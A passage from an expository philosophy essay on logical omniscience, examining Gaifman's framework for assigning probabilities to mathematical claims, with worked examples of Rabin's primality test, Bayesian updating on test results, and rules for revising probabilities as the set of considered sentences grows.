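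Hacking's reason is that people can only be held to what they know, and this agent doesn't know β. In Gaifman's framework, the agent's limitation is instead that it may lack a sentence that a proof needs. An agent who has all three sentences needs only one use of modus ponens. Excusing the agent from that step would also mean giving up condition (III), which makes probabilities respect the local ordering.

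Pettigrew illustrates his version of Hacking's theory with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but the person hasn't noticed. The person has ruled out none of the eight ways of making these sentences true or false, so any credences are permissible, even a lower credence in C than in either A or B. Once the person notices that C is "A or B", only four of the eight remain, and C must be at least as probable as A and as B.

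The same method works for α, α → β and β. Knowing α and α → β rules out six of the eight combinations. One of the remaining two has β true and the other has β false, so β can have any probability. But the combination with β false breaks the truth table for "if ... then". An agent who understands "if ... then" has presumably ruled it out, and then β must have probability 1.

Pettigrew considers a related objection, that a sentence might be true in all of a person's remaining worlds without the person realising it. He replies that only the person's own cognitive activity rules out worlds, so this "cannot happen without you realising it". That doesn't seem to follow. Someone could learn on Monday that 7 divides 91, on Tuesday that 91 is not prime if 7 divides it, and on Wednesday how "if ... then" works. Each lesson rules out some worlds, and together they rule out every world in which 91 is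 prime, but the person may never have considered the three together. To allow this person a credence of 0.3, Pettigrew has to say that one of the lessons did not really rule out the worlds it seemed to.

Gaifman's position has its own difficulty, because a reasoner can escape criticism by leaving a sentence out of the pool. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, which Dogramaci discusses, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. If "Kelly is in danger" is not in her pool, her probabilities do not violate Gaifman's conditions, although she has clearly made a serious mistake.

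Dogramaci revises Hacking's theory to deal with such cases. He replaces "knows" with "can know", since otherwise people could escape the axioms by refusing to believe something. On his view, people can know what follows by a simple step, but they can't know a remote consequence such as Fermat's last theorem without a proof. He also adds a rule that Hacking did not state. If you have considered p and q, and can know that p isn't true while q is false, you should be at least as confident of q as of p. This is close to Gaifman's condition (III), with "considered" roughly corresponding to "in the pool". But Dogramaci's rule also covers sentences that a person ought to have considered, so it applies to Kelly.

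The restriction to what people consider, or ought to consider, comes from Gilbert Harman, who argued that people should not clutter their minds with pointless consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". It also keeps Dogramaci's rule from leading to omniscience, because a person need not consider every line of a long proof. So Dogramaci's theory, like Gaifman's, limits the sentences rather than the number of proof steps.

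According to *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2020), some attempts to avoid logical omniscience replace it with a different idealization, while others give up all logical competence. Hacking's two axioms can be criticized for giving up logical competence, because they let an agent assign probability 0.3 to a conclusion even when it is one step away. Gaifman's account is more open to the criticism that it substitutes another idealization, because his agents never miss a step between sentences in the pool.

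### Does "undefined" describe someone with an opinion?

An undefined probability makes sense for someone who has never thought about β, but not for someone who, when asked whether 91 is prime, says "probably" and would pay 69 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. This person has an opinion about β, and 0.3 describes it reasonably well. If α and α → β are in the pool, Gaifman has to call this person's probabilities incoherent, and they are also incoherent in the version over the Boolean closure.

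He could reply that the pool contains only what the person is using at the moment. Someone asked about 91 may not have "7 divides 91" in mind, even though they would agree to it at once if asked. Then α is not in the pool, and the person can coherently give β a probability of 0.3. But now one of the premises, instead of the conclusion, lacks a probability. Pr(α) is undefined, although this person has known for years that 7 divides 91.

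Schwarz thinks that cases like this call for a model of how agents store and retrieve information, and how this affects their choices. He thinks merely revising Bayesianism to let necessary truths have probabilities below 1 is unhelpful. A pool of sentences that changed with each question would be a crude model of retrieval, but Gaifman's four conditions don't determine which stored sentences a question should bring into the pool.

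## How can the primality of a particular number have a probability between 0 and 1?

To apply his conditions to a large number t, Gaifman has to choose a pool of sentences. His pool contains "t is prime", which means that t is greater than 1 and no y between 1 and t divides it. The pool contains only a few instances of this general sentence, such as "2 does not divide t" and "3 does not divide t". It also contains sentences about test numbers drawn at random, such as "the first number drawn is a witness for t", which means that testing t with that number proves t is not prime.

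The general sentence entails all its instances. If the pool contained a local proof that one instance is false, along with the conditional linking that instance to "t is prime", then "t is prime" would have to get probability 0. But for a 400-bit number, a pool with a few dozen instances usually won't determine whether it is prime.

### A small case: 91

Suppose someone has checked that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91 but hasn't tried 7. Their pool contains "91 is prime", the three instances they have checked, and the conditionals from "91 is prime" to each instance. Nothing in it proves or refutes "91 is prime", so conditions (I) to (IV) allow any probability from 0 to 1.

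The person can choose a sensible prior probability by looking at how often similar numbers are prime. From 2 to 99, 25 numbers have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, and all of these are prime except 49, 77 and 91. This suggests a prior probability of 22/25, or 0.88. The figure depends on the comparison group, since 10 of the 12 such numbers from 50 to 99 are prime, which would give 0.83.

The person then tries a randomized test. They pick a random base b from 1 to 90 and find the remainder when b^45 is divided by 91. The exponent is 45 because 90 = 2 × 45. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90, so any other remainder proves that 91 is not prime, and b is then called a witness. Bases 2 and 3 are both witnesses, because they give remainders of 57 and 27. But base 9 gives 1, because 9^3 = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1 and 9^45 = (9^3)^15. So 91 passes the test with base 9, although 91 = 7 × 13.

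We can count the bases that mislead in this way:

1. b^45 leaves remainder 1 on division by 91 exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by both 7 and 13.
2. If 7 does not divide b, then b^6 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7, so b^45 leaves the same remainder as b^3. That is 1 when b itself leaves 1, 2 or 4.
3. If 13 does not divide b, then b^12 leaves remainder 1 on division by 13, so b^45 leaves the same remainder as b^9. That is 1 when b leaves 1, 3 or 9.
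4. Each of the nine pairs of remainders belongs to exactly one base from 1 to 90. These bases are 1, 9, 16, 22, 29, 53, 74, 79 and 81.
5. Since 45 is odd, 91 − b gives a remainder of 90 whenever b gives a remainder of 1. This adds 10, 12, 17, 38, 62, 69, 75, 82 and 90.

So 18 of the 90 bases, or one in five, mislead. The person testing 91 can't calculate this without knowing its factors, but they can accept as an axiom the computer scientist Michael Rabin's theorem that at most a quarter of the bases mislead for any odd number that is not prime.

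In the version of Gaifman's framework that covers the Boolean closure, the person's probabilities before the draw could look like this:

| Row | Weight |
|---|---|
| 91 is prime, b is not a witness | 0.88 |
| 91 is prime, b is a witness | 0 |
| 91 is not prime, b is not a witness | at most 0.03 |
| 91 is not prime, b is a witness | at least 0.09 |

The second row has no weight because the person accepts "if b is a witness, then 91 is not prime". The third has a weight of at most 0.03, a quarter of the 0.12 given to "91 is not prime". When the person draws 9 and finds that 91 passes, conditionalization removes the two rows in which b is a witness. The probability that 91 is prime is then at least 0.88/0.91, or about 0.967.

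The test has therefore made the person more confident that 91 is prime, which is false. They did nothing unreasonable, though. The random draw had a four in five chance of showing that 91 is composite, but it happened not to.

### How the randomized tests work

Both relevant tests start from a theorem of Fermat's: if n is prime and does not divide b, then b^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Testing for this property alone is unreliable because some composite numbers have it for nearly every base. For example, 1729 = 7 × 13 × 19 passes Fermat's test with every base not divisible by 7, 13 or 19.

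Rabin published his test in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980), building on work by Gary Miller. For an odd number n it goes as follows:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2^s × d, with d odd.
2. Draw b at random from 1 to n − 1, and find the remainder of b^d on division by n.
3. Square the remainder s − 1 times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by n.
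4. If the first remainder is 1, or if any of the remainders is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise b is a witness.

A prime n always passes the test. One more squaring would give b^(n−1), which leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's theorem. So either the remainders are all 1, or some remainder r other than 1 has a square that leaves remainder 1. In the second case n divides r² − 1, which is (r − 1)(r + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, and n can't divide r − 1 because r isn't 1, so r must be n − 1.

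Composite numbers may have other values of r whose squares leave remainder 1, and the test often finds one. For 1729, n − 1 is 2^6 × 27. With base 2, the first remainder is 645, the second is 1065 and the third is 1. The square of 1065 therefore leaves remainder 1, although 1065 is neither 1 nor 1728. This proves that 1729 is not prime, but it doesn't directly produce a factor as trial division does.

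Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen had published a different test in *A Fast Monte-Carlo Test for Primality* (1977). If n is an odd prime that does not divide b, then dividing b^((n−1)/2) by n leaves remainder 1 when some square leaves the same remainder as b, and n − 1 when no square does. For prime n, the Jacobi symbol is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, and it can be calculated quickly without factorizing n. The test calculates both and compares them, and if they disagree, n is not prime. If n is composite, at most half of the bases b fail to reveal this, against at most a quarter in Rabin's test. For 91, the same 18 bases fail in both tests.

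Gaifman changes his notation for a positive result during his paper. Here, a positive result always means that the test has found a witness, which proves that the number is not prime. A negative result, or a pass, is only evidence that the number is prime.

Both tests are fast because one can compute a large power by repeated squaring. For a 400-bit number, computing b^d takes about 400 squarings and at most about 400 other multiplications, and no number in the calculation is longer than 800 bits. Trial division of the same number could take 10^60 steps.

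The bound of one quarter for Rabin's test can hardly be improved. If p and 2p − 1 are both prime, and p leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, their product has about as many misleading bases as the theorem allows. Two such products are 91 = 7 × 13 and 703 = 19 × 37. For 703, 162 of the 702 bases are misleading, or 23 per cent, and the proportion approaches a quarter as the products get larger.

### From test results to a probability

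Suppose a number passes k of Rabin's tests, with a fresh base drawn independently each time. Let p be the prior probability that the number is prime, and let q be the probability of k passes if it is not. A prime always passes, so the total probability of k passes is p + (1 − p)q. Bayes's rule gives

Pr(not prime given k passes) = (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q).

By Rabin's theorem, q is at most 4^−k. The right-hand side increases with q, so substituting 4^−k for q gives an upper bound on the probability that the number is not prime.

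Each pass divides the odds against primality by at least four. If p is 1/1000, those odds start at 999 to 1, and ten passes divide them by at least 4^10, or 1,048,576. The probability that the number is not prime is then at most about 0.00095.

If a number is not prime, the probability that it passes ten times is at most 4^−10, about one in a million. The probability that a number is not prime, given that it has passed ten times, is a different quantity. Here the figure for it is about a thousand times larger, because composite numbers were so much more common than primes to begin with. *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* (1988), by Pierre Beauchemin, Gilles Brassard and colleagues, warns against confusing the two.

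The difference is more striking with Solovay and Strassen's test. Ten passes divide the odds against primality by at least 2^10, or 1,024, so a prior of 1/1000 that the number is prime guarantees a posterior of only about 0.51. Someone who read 2^−10 as the chance of error would instead be 99.9 per cent sure that the number is prime.

In this calculation, the figure of one quarter is much less controversial than the prior. Once the person accepts Rabin's theorem, one quarter comes from the random draw of a base, just as 1/6 comes from the roll of a die. The prior doesn't come from any draw, because nobody chose 91 or 2^400 − 593 at random. Gaifman's four conditions don't supply either figure. An agent could satisfy all of them and still ignore the result of every test, so the calculation also needs the assumption that credences should match the chances of a fair draw.

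### A number near 2^400

Gaifman's main example is 2^400 − 593, a 121-digit number. Rabin reported in the 1970s that his test had identified it as the largest prime below 2^400.

By the prime number theorem, about one number in ln x is prime near a large number x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Equivalently, as T. D. Noe comments in OEIS, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the average gap between consecutive primes near 2^n should be about n × ln 2, which is about 277 for n = 400. A person who knows only the size of a number near 2^400 can therefore reasonably assign a prior probability of 1/277 to its being prime.

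Ten passes then leave a probability of at most 1 in 3,800 that the number is not prime. The person can do better by first checking some small divisors, because each divisor they rule out raises the prior:

| What the person knows besides the size | Prior | Bound on "not prime" after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/277 | 1 in 3,800 |
| the number is odd | 1/139 | 1 in 7,600 |
| it has no prime factor below 100 | 1/33 | 1 in 32,000 |

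These checks add a few more instances of "no y between 1 and t divides t" to the pool. Each instance is easy to establish. For example, 2^3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so 2^400, which is (2^3)^133 × 2, leaves remainder 2. Since 593 leaves remainder 5, 2^400 − 593 leaves remainder 4, so 7 does not divide it.

The exact prior soon matters little. After the number has passed the test twenty times, the probability of "not prime" is at most 1 in 4 billion for someone whose prior probability of "prime" was 1/277, and 1 in 34 billion for someone whose prior was 1/33.

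The formula above needs no correction even if 2^400 − 593 was found by a search, as long as the draws are independent. Someone looking for the largest prime below 2^400 would test 2^400 − 1, 2^400 − 3 and so on, and stop at the first number to pass. With enough attempts, a composite number would eventually pass, but a prime would also stop the search, and the search reaches each candidate only if all the earlier ones have failed. So at each candidate, the chance of stopping at a prime and the chance of stopping at a composite number are in the same ratio as if that candidate were the only one tested.

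There are 296 odd numbers between 2^400 − 593 and 2^400. A witness for each of them would prove that none is prime, so the only uncertain part of Rabin's claim is that 2^400 − 593 is prime. The distance of 593 is not surprising, because it is only a little over twice the average gap between primes near 2^400. In OEIS's *Difference between 2^n and the nearest prime*, the distance down to the nearest prime is 1 from 2^61 and 231 from 2^71, where 231 is nearly five times the average gap.

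### From an unspecified number to a particular one

The prior of 1/277 is the frequency of primes among many numbers, but the claim is about a single number. Gaifman gets from one to the other in two steps. He first considers a number ξ, about which the agent knows only facts such as its size. The agent can reasonably give "ξ is prime" the probability 1/277, and raise this probability as ξ passes tests. Gaifman then replaces ξ with the term t, which in this example is "2^400 − 593".

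Standard probability theory does not allow the second stage. An omniscient agent could also give "ξ is prime" the probability 1/277 if they didn't know which number ξ was. But on learning that ξ = 2^400 − 593, they would have to change the probability to 0 or 1 at once, because they would already know whether 2^400 − 593 is prime. Gaifman's agent may keep the same probability after learning this. If the pool contains no sentences bearing on t's primality beyond those the agent had already taken into account for ξ, the agent has no reason within the pool to treat t differently.

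The two probabilities come apart when the pool does contain such sentences. 2^400 − 592 is about the same size as 2^400 − 593, but it is obviously even, so its probability of being prime should be 0. A slightly less obvious case is 2^400 − 9. Since 2^400 is the square of 2^200 and 9 is the square of 3, the school identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y) gives

2^400 − 9 = (2^200 − 3)(2^200 + 3).

An agent with the right instance of this identity in the pool can prove in a few lines, without any division, that 2^400 − 9 is not prime. The identity does not help with 2^400 − 593 because 593 is not a square.

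The same identity works for 91, which is 100 − 9, or (10 − 3)(10 + 3). Someone who thinks of the number as "100 − 9" may notice its factors sooner than someone who thinks of it as "91". In Gaifman's account, "91 is prime" and "100 − 9 is prime" are different sentences, so they can have different probabilities until the agent's pool contains a way to derive each from the other, for example through "91 = 100 − 9".

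Special knowledge can also raise the probability. Since 401 is prime, every prime factor of 2^401 − 1 is one more than a multiple of 802. The number therefore has no prime factor below 803, which raises a reasonable prior from 1 in 278 to about 1 in 23. A person who knew this and still used the prior for an arbitrary number of the same size would be ignoring relevant information. Similar facts apply to all the numbers on Mersenne's list.

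So the step from ξ to t is a judgement, rather than a logical inference, that the agent has taken into account everything in the pool that bears on t. This seems reasonable for 2^400 − 593, since nothing about the way the number is written suggests whether it is prime, but each term needs its own judgement.

Once the agent has a probability for "t is prime", condition (III) also constrains the probabilities of that sentence's consequences. Let g be "there is a prime between 2^400 − 600 and 2^400". If t is prime, then g is true. Suppose the pool contains g and a local proof of this conditional. After ten passes, "t is prime" has a probability of at least 0.9997, so g must have at least that probability too.

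The consequence may well be more probable than the claim that entails it. Before any tests, "t is prime" had a probability of 1/277. But a typical stretch of 600 numbers of this size should contain about two primes, and the chance that it contains at least one is roughly 0.88. So g was already likely, since it would also be true if some other number in the range were prime.

The same rule can connect the primality of a particular number to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that would imply precise facts about how primes are distributed. Miller used the hypothesis to construct a primality test that needs no randomness. Eric Bach later sharpened the result, showing that the hypothesis implies that every odd composite number n has a witness below 2(ln n)². For a 400-bit number this limit is about 154,000. Suppose an agent tests t with every base up to the limit and finds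 no witness. If the pool contains the resulting proof of "if the hypothesis is true, then t is prime", as well as the hypothesis and "t is prime", condition (III) makes "t is prime" at least as probable as the hypothesis. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis must then give "t is prime" a probability of at least 0.9. Ten random bases gave a much higher lower limit, 0.9997, with far less computation, although they can't supply a proof even if the hypothesis is true.

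### The Statistician's Stooge

The statistician I. J. Good had a related idea, the "Statistician's Stooge", an imaginary assistant who sees details that the statistician has agreed not to see. The statistician can then use simple probabilities that those details would complicate.

For primality, the Stooge would pick a number near 2^400, run the tests and report only that the number passed ten times. This would in effect turn t back into ξ, because the statistician would be uncertain about which number the Stooge had picked. The statistician could therefore assign the number a prior probability of 1/277 of being prime and update it by Bayes's rule without departing from the standard axioms.

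The Stooge could also hide the bases. Rabin's bound applies to a base drawn at random, but in practice the person sees which base was drawn. Every odd number n passes with bases 1 and n − 1, so a person who sees that the draw produced 1 has learned nothing about whether the number is prime. They should leave their credence unchanged, even though a randomly drawn base still misleads at most a quarter of the time. For a large number, the chance of drawing either of these bases is negligible. But using the bound after seeing any other base also assumes that the person knows nothing special about how that base behaves with that number. Someone who has the list of 18 misleading bases for 91, which includes 9, should ignore the fact that 91 passes with base 9.

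Gaifman's agent knows that the number is 2^400 − 593 and can write down all its digits. They are uncertain only because they can't prove or refute its primality using the sentences in the pool. This seems closer to the situation of real mathematicians. It also gives the agent a reason to keep thinking about the number, whereas the statistician has agreed to treat its identity as unknown.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane object to this kind of substitution in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). When someone replaces the particular quantity in a mathematical claim with an unspecified one, even a respectable prior for the unspecified quantity may not express what they think about the original claim. For example, a person might think it fairly likely that 2^400 − 593 is prime because they half remember seeing it in a list of primes. The prior of 1/277 for ξ expresses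 only what they think about an arbitrary number of that size.

This objection applies to Gaifman's use of ξ as well as to the Stooge, but I think it is less serious for Gaifman's account. His conditions don't require "t is prime" and "ξ is prime" to have the same probability, so the person with the half-memory can start from a higher prior. The objection does show that the number 1/277 needs a defence from outside the framework. The best available defence is that the person has no other information, which fails whenever they have some.

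### Tests on random numbers and on chosen ones

Research on primality tests has since given the distinction between ξ and t some practical importance. Rabin's bound of one quarter holds for every odd composite number, including the worst ones, such as 91, but most composite numbers have far fewer misleading bases. Even for a number as small as 77, only 2 of the 76 bases are misleading.

In *Average Case Error Estimates for the Strong Probable Prime Test* (1993), Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance worked out how much this helps. They showed that if a procedure draws random odd numbers of k bits until one passes a single round of the test, that number is composite with probability at most k² × 4^(2 − √k). For k = 400 this is 160,000 × 4^−18, or less than 1 in 400,000.

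For an odd number near 2^400, the odds against primality start at about 138 to 1. Rabin's bound guarantees only that one pass reduces them to about 34 to 1 or lower, which makes the probability that the number is prime at least 3 per cent. Damgård and colleagues' result makes it more than 99.999 per cent. Both figures are correct, since 3 per cent is only a lower bound. But the second figure applies to a number actually drawn at random, and a person may use it for 2^400 − 593 only if they judge this number typical of such draws.

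The judgement can be badly wrong if someone else chose the number. In *Constructing Carmichael Numbers Which Are Strong Pseudoprimes to Several Bases* (1995), François Arnault built a 397-digit composite number that passes Rabin's test with every prime base below 307. A program that used only those bases would always accept it as prime. At least three quarters of all the number's bases are still witnesses, as Rabin's theorem requires, but the theorem gives no guarantee about bases that someone can predict.

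Martin Albrecht, Jake Massimo and colleagues tried this kind of attack on working software in *Prime and Prejudice* (2018). They constructed 2,048-bit composite numbers that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, accepted as prime with probability 1/16 in its default configuration. OpenSSL ran only two rounds of Rabin's test on numbers of that length. Two rounds are plenty for a number drawn at random, but a composite number chosen to fool the test can pass each round with a probability of about 1/4, and therefore both rounds with a probability of about 1/16. The researchers also constructed composites that always passed the test in another library, GNU GMP, at its recommended minimum number of rounds, because its choice of bases was predictable.

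In practice, the number of rounds depends on where the number came from. Under the United States standard for digital signatures, FIPS 186-5 (2023), software that generates its own random candidates for a key needs only a few rounds. Someone who receives a number from a stranger needs many more. Albrecht and colleagues recommend enough rounds to rely on the worst-case bound alone, and newer versions of OpenSSL run at least 64, for which that bound is 4^−64, or 2^−128. In Gaifman's terms, the sentence "a stranger chose this number" bears on t, so the agent shouldn't ignore it when choosing a prior or an error rate.

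### Has anyone proved that 2^400 − 593 is prime?

When Rabin devised his test, nobody knew a method without randomness that was guaranteed to decide the primality of any number in a reasonable time. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena announced one, which they published as *PRIMES Is in P* in 2004, the same year as Gaifman's paper. Their algorithm always gives the right answer, and the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Their proof doesn't rely on the generalized Riemann hypothesis or any other conjecture.

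An agent who knows that the algorithm exists still doesn't know what it would output for t, so this result has limited bearing on Gaifman's argument. But the algorithm does make it much easier to find out whether a 121-digit number is prime than it was in the 1970s.

To prove that a number of no special form is prime, people generally use a different method, based on elliptic curves, which is faster on the numbers they actually test. It makes random choices while searching for a proof, but once it finds one, it produces a certificate that anyone can check. It has proved the primality of numbers with tens of thousands of digits. An ordinary computer can run it on a 121-digit number, such as 2^400 − 593, in seconds or less. A published certificate for 2^400 − 593 is hard to find, perhaps because producing one is now so routine that few people would bother to publish it.

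For small numbers, Rabin's test can provide a proof. Mathematicians have checked that 2047 = 23 × 89 is the smallest composite number that passes with base 2. An agent who accepts this as an axiom can settle the primality of any odd number below 2047 with one test. The remainder of 57 already proves that 91 is composite. For 97, a pass with base 2 completes a proof that it is prime, provided the required sentences are in the pool. With the first twelve primes as bases, the same method works for every number up to about 3 × 10^23.

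Much longer numbers often remain only probable primes, meaning that they have passed a fixed number of randomized tests. McCranie (1999) started an OEIS list of exponents k for which 2^k − 3 is prime, and a 2008 note records that one contributor verified the fortieth entry "with 20 iterations of Miller-Rabin test". Another contributor added the next entry as a probable prime. In the Bayesian calculation, the probability of error depends on the prior as well as the number of iterations. If the exponent were 200,000, the prior probability of being prime, based on size alone, would be about 1 in 139,000. Twenty passes would then guarantee an error probability of at most about 1 in 8 million, rather than 4^−20, which is about 1 in a trillion.

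Other lists separate proofs from test results, though not completely. The Top 5000 Primes (2007), in its entry for 321 × 2^514041 − 1, says it is a list "for proven primes only". It adds that its editors cannot check every kind of proof, but at least try small divisors and run a probable-prime test on every entry. If the editors did not check an entry's proof, a reader who trusts the entry is relying partly on the person who submitted it and partly on the same sort of evidence Rabin had for 2^400 − 593.

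A better example today of uncertain primality is the number written as 8,177,207 ones in a row. It passed probable-prime tests in 2021, but it is far too long for the methods that can prove an arbitrary number prime.

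## What may change when the set of sentences changes?

Gaifman's conditions apply to one pool of sentences at a time, so they don't require probabilities from different pools to agree. For a 50-digit number n, the sentences "3 divides n" and "3 divides the sum of the digits of n" are equivalent. Someone who hasn't added up the digits may reasonably give the first sentence a probability of 1/3. If another person's pool contains the second sentence and an addition that proves it, that person must give the second sentence probability 1. Both people can satisfy the conditions.

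The framework permits the following differences between pools:

- The same sentence may have different probabilities. "91 is prime" can have a probability of 0.88 in one pool, but must have 0 in a pool that contains a proof from 91 = 7 × 13.
- Equivalent sentences may have different probabilities, as in the example of the digits.
- A sentence may have a probability in one pool and none in another.

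People have much less freedom in assigning probabilities inside a pool, where all of Gaifman's conditions apply. For example, anyone whose pool contains both sentences about n, and a proof of each from the other, must give the two sentences the same probability.

The two pools may belong to one person at different times. The account so far allows that person to give a sentence a probability of 0.7 on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday, after adding one irrelevant sentence to the pool. Gaifman therefore proposes a rule for growing pools.

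### Conditioning on what the larger pool proves

Suppose the pool grows from S to S*, and the agent's probabilities change from Pr to Pr*. Some of the old sentences may now have local proofs that they lacked before. Gaifman's rule is that the agent should conditionalize on these sentences. If D is their conjunction, then for every X in the algebra of the old pool,

Pr*(X) = Pr(X given D) = Pr(X ∧ D) / Pr(D).

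Gaifman calls this rule only "a plausible requirement", and it doesn't follow from the conditions on a single pool. If nothing new about the old sentences can be proved in the larger pool, their probabilities stay the same. The rule needs probabilities for conjunctions such as X ∧ D, so the version over the Boolean closure suits it better than the four conditions alone.

In the earlier example, a is "n is a multiple of 1001" and c is "n is a multiple of 13". The agent assigned probability 0.7 to a and only 0.4 to c, because the pool lacked the two axioms that connect them through m, "n is a multiple of 91". Suppose the agent now adds m, the axioms a → m and m → c, and the five lines given earlier that combine two such conditionals into one. The pool then contains a seven-line proof of a → c.

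The old probability of a → c was 0.6. Conditioning on it removes the row in which a is true and c is false, and divides the other weights by 0.6:

| Row | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| a true, c true | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| a true, c false | 0.4 | 0 |
| a false, c true | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| a false, c false | 0.2 | 1/3 |

Pr(a) falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and Pr(c) rises from 0.4 to 2/3. The agent no longer thinks that a is more likely than c.

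Under this rule, a proof of a → c can never raise the probability of a or lower that of c. The proof removes the row where a is true and c is false, so all the lost weight comes from a and ¬c. Learning that a claim has a further consequence therefore tends to make the claim less probable, unless the agent was already certain of the consequence.

Instead of conditioning, the agent could make the probabilities coherent again by moving the 0.4 from the excluded row to the row where a and c are both true, which would leave a at 0.7 and raise c to 0.8. This might seem natural to someone who trusts the friend who said that n was a multiple of 1001, and who never had a particular reason to doubt that 13 divides it. One argument for conditioning is that the proof shows only that one combination is impossible. It gives no reason to change the proportions among the other three, which conditioning keeps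 at 3 to 1 to 2. But this argument works only if the old weights reflected the agent's considered opinions. If the agent gave 0.4 to the excluded row only because they hadn't thought of 91, they may want to reconsider the other weights too.

### False certainties and new sentences

The rule gives no answer when Pr(D) = 0, because it would require dividing by zero. One of the earlier pools contained p, p → q, q → r and r but not q, and the conditions allowed the agent to give r probability 0. Adding q to the pool gives r a local proof, so the agent has to condition on a sentence they had given probability 0. The larger pool does have coherent probabilities, with r at 1, but the rule can't derive them from the old ones.

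An agent can avoid this by giving positive weight to every row of the truth table that the accepted axioms leave open. Pr(D) is then positive whenever the larger pool has any coherent probabilities over its Boolean closure, because in that case the axioms leave open at least one row of the larger table. That row makes each old sentence true or false, so it corresponds to a row of the old table, which had positive weight. D is true in that row because the larger pool proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues list a similar requirement for good mathematical reasoning, which is to avoid extreme beliefs about mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved.

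This precaution doesn't help an agent who has accepted a false axiom. If the larger pool refutes the axiom, as Cole's factorization would have refuted Mersenne's, no probabilities can satisfy the conditions until the agent gives up one of their axioms. The rule doesn't determine which one. The choice is easy in Mersenne's case because anyone can check the multiplication, but it would be harder if a long new proof contradicted a theorem that mathematicians had trusted for decades.

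The rule also doesn't give probabilities to new sentences. In the larger pool, m must be at least as probable as a and at most as probable as c, so Pr*(m) can be anything from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent could choose a value by counting. Among the multiples of 13 that are not multiples of 1001, 10 in 76 are multiples of 91, so dividing the 1/6 for "a false, c true" in that proportion gives m a probability of about 0.52. This figure is reasonable, but it depends on the agent's knowledge of how multiples are spread out, not on Gaifman's rule. A new sentence with no proved connection to the old ones, such as "n is a multiple of 17", could have any probability.

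### Two routes to the same pool

This freedom over new sentences is awkward because it lets an agent's final probabilities depend on the order in which the pool grew. In an example that is not Gaifman's, a long printed column of numbers has a total that should be close to a million. Let a now be "the numbers add up to more than a million", and let s be "the numbers, rounded to the nearest thousand, add up to more than a million".

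1. At first the pool contains only a and ¬a, and Pr(a) = 0.5.
2. The agent adds s without doing any sums. The larger pool proves nothing new about a, so a stays at 0.5. The agent thinks the two totals will probably fall on the same side of a million, and gives 0.4 to each of a ∧ s and ¬a ∧ ¬s, and 0.1 to each of a ∧ ¬s and ¬a ∧ s.
3. The agent adds up the rounded numbers and puts this calculation in the pool, which now proves s. Since s was in the previous pool, the rule requires conditioning on it, and Pr(a) becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

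Now suppose the agent adds s and the calculation in a single step. The old pool contained only a and ¬a, and the larger pool proves neither, so the rule keeps a at 0.5. On both routes the agent ends up with the same pool, axioms and proof of s, but a must have probability 0.8 on one route and 0.5 on the other.

The two routes agree only if the agent thinks that s has no bearing on a. Applying the rule in one step therefore amounts to assuming that new theorems are irrelevant to the old sentences unless they help to prove or refute those sentences. That assumption is wrong here because a rounded total is good evidence about the exact one. It would also be wrong for Gaifman's example of primality. Passing Rabin's test makes the agent more confident that a number is prime because the sentence "b is a witness" already had a probability before the calculation. If this sentence and the calculation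 had entered the pool together, the rule would have left the probability of primality unchanged.

One could require agents to add each sentence before adding its proof. People can often do this before a calculation, because they know which question it will answer. But a proof may depend on an intermediate result that nobody had thought of. The agent would then have to ask what probability they would have given that result, and Gaifman's conditions hardly restrict the answer.

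Economists face a similar problem when they study growing awareness, in which people come to consider possibilities they had never thought of. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) discusses Karni and Vierø's principle of reverse Bayesianism, under which old events keep their relative probabilities when a person becomes aware of new ones. The agent in the example follows this principle when it adds s without a proof. *Unforeseen Evidence* also describes a more general principle, extended Bayesianism, which adds a conditioning step after the expansion. Gaifman's rule could take the same form. The agent would first extend the old probabilities to all the new sentences, then condition on everything the larger pool proves, including new sentences like s.

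This would allow the probability of a to reach 0.8 in one step, but it would also allow any other probability from 0 to 1, depending on how the agent divides the weights between s and ¬s. If a ∧ s and ¬a ∧ ¬s each get 0.5, the probability of a ends at 1, and if a ∧ ¬s and ¬a ∧ s each get 0.5, it ends at 0. The extended version therefore lets the agent use relevant evidence that Gaifman's version may ignore, but it gives almost no guidance about how much that evidence should count, whereas Gaifman's version gives a definite answer.

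The comparison with growing awareness is inexact because Gaifman's agent may know an axiom without using it. Agents in models of awareness can also have opinions about what they have missed. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), for example, includes agents who assign probability 0 to being unaware of two basic propositions, and then become aware of two. Gaifman's agent assigns no probability to the pool being incomplete unless the pool contains a sentence about this.

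The order of proofs can stop probabilities from ever settling down, even when every sentence has a probability from the start. The forum post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows this for agents who start with a computable probability distribution and condition on the fact that certain sentences have proofs. By choosing the order of the proofs, an adversary can drive the probability of a wide variety of sentences up or down as much as they like. A sequel, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, reports that this also holds for agents who condition on the theorems themselves, which is closer to Gaifman's rule.

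The example of multiples shows how such manipulation could work. A proof of a → c lowered the probability of a, and a proof of ¬a → d, for some d that the agent was unsure of, would raise it. An adversary with an endless supply of both kinds of proof could alternate between them. However, if all the sentences already have probabilities, two agents who condition on the same finite set of theorems will end up with the same probabilities, whatever the order. In the example of the column of numbers, the results differ after a single theorem because s had a probability beforehand on only one of the routes.

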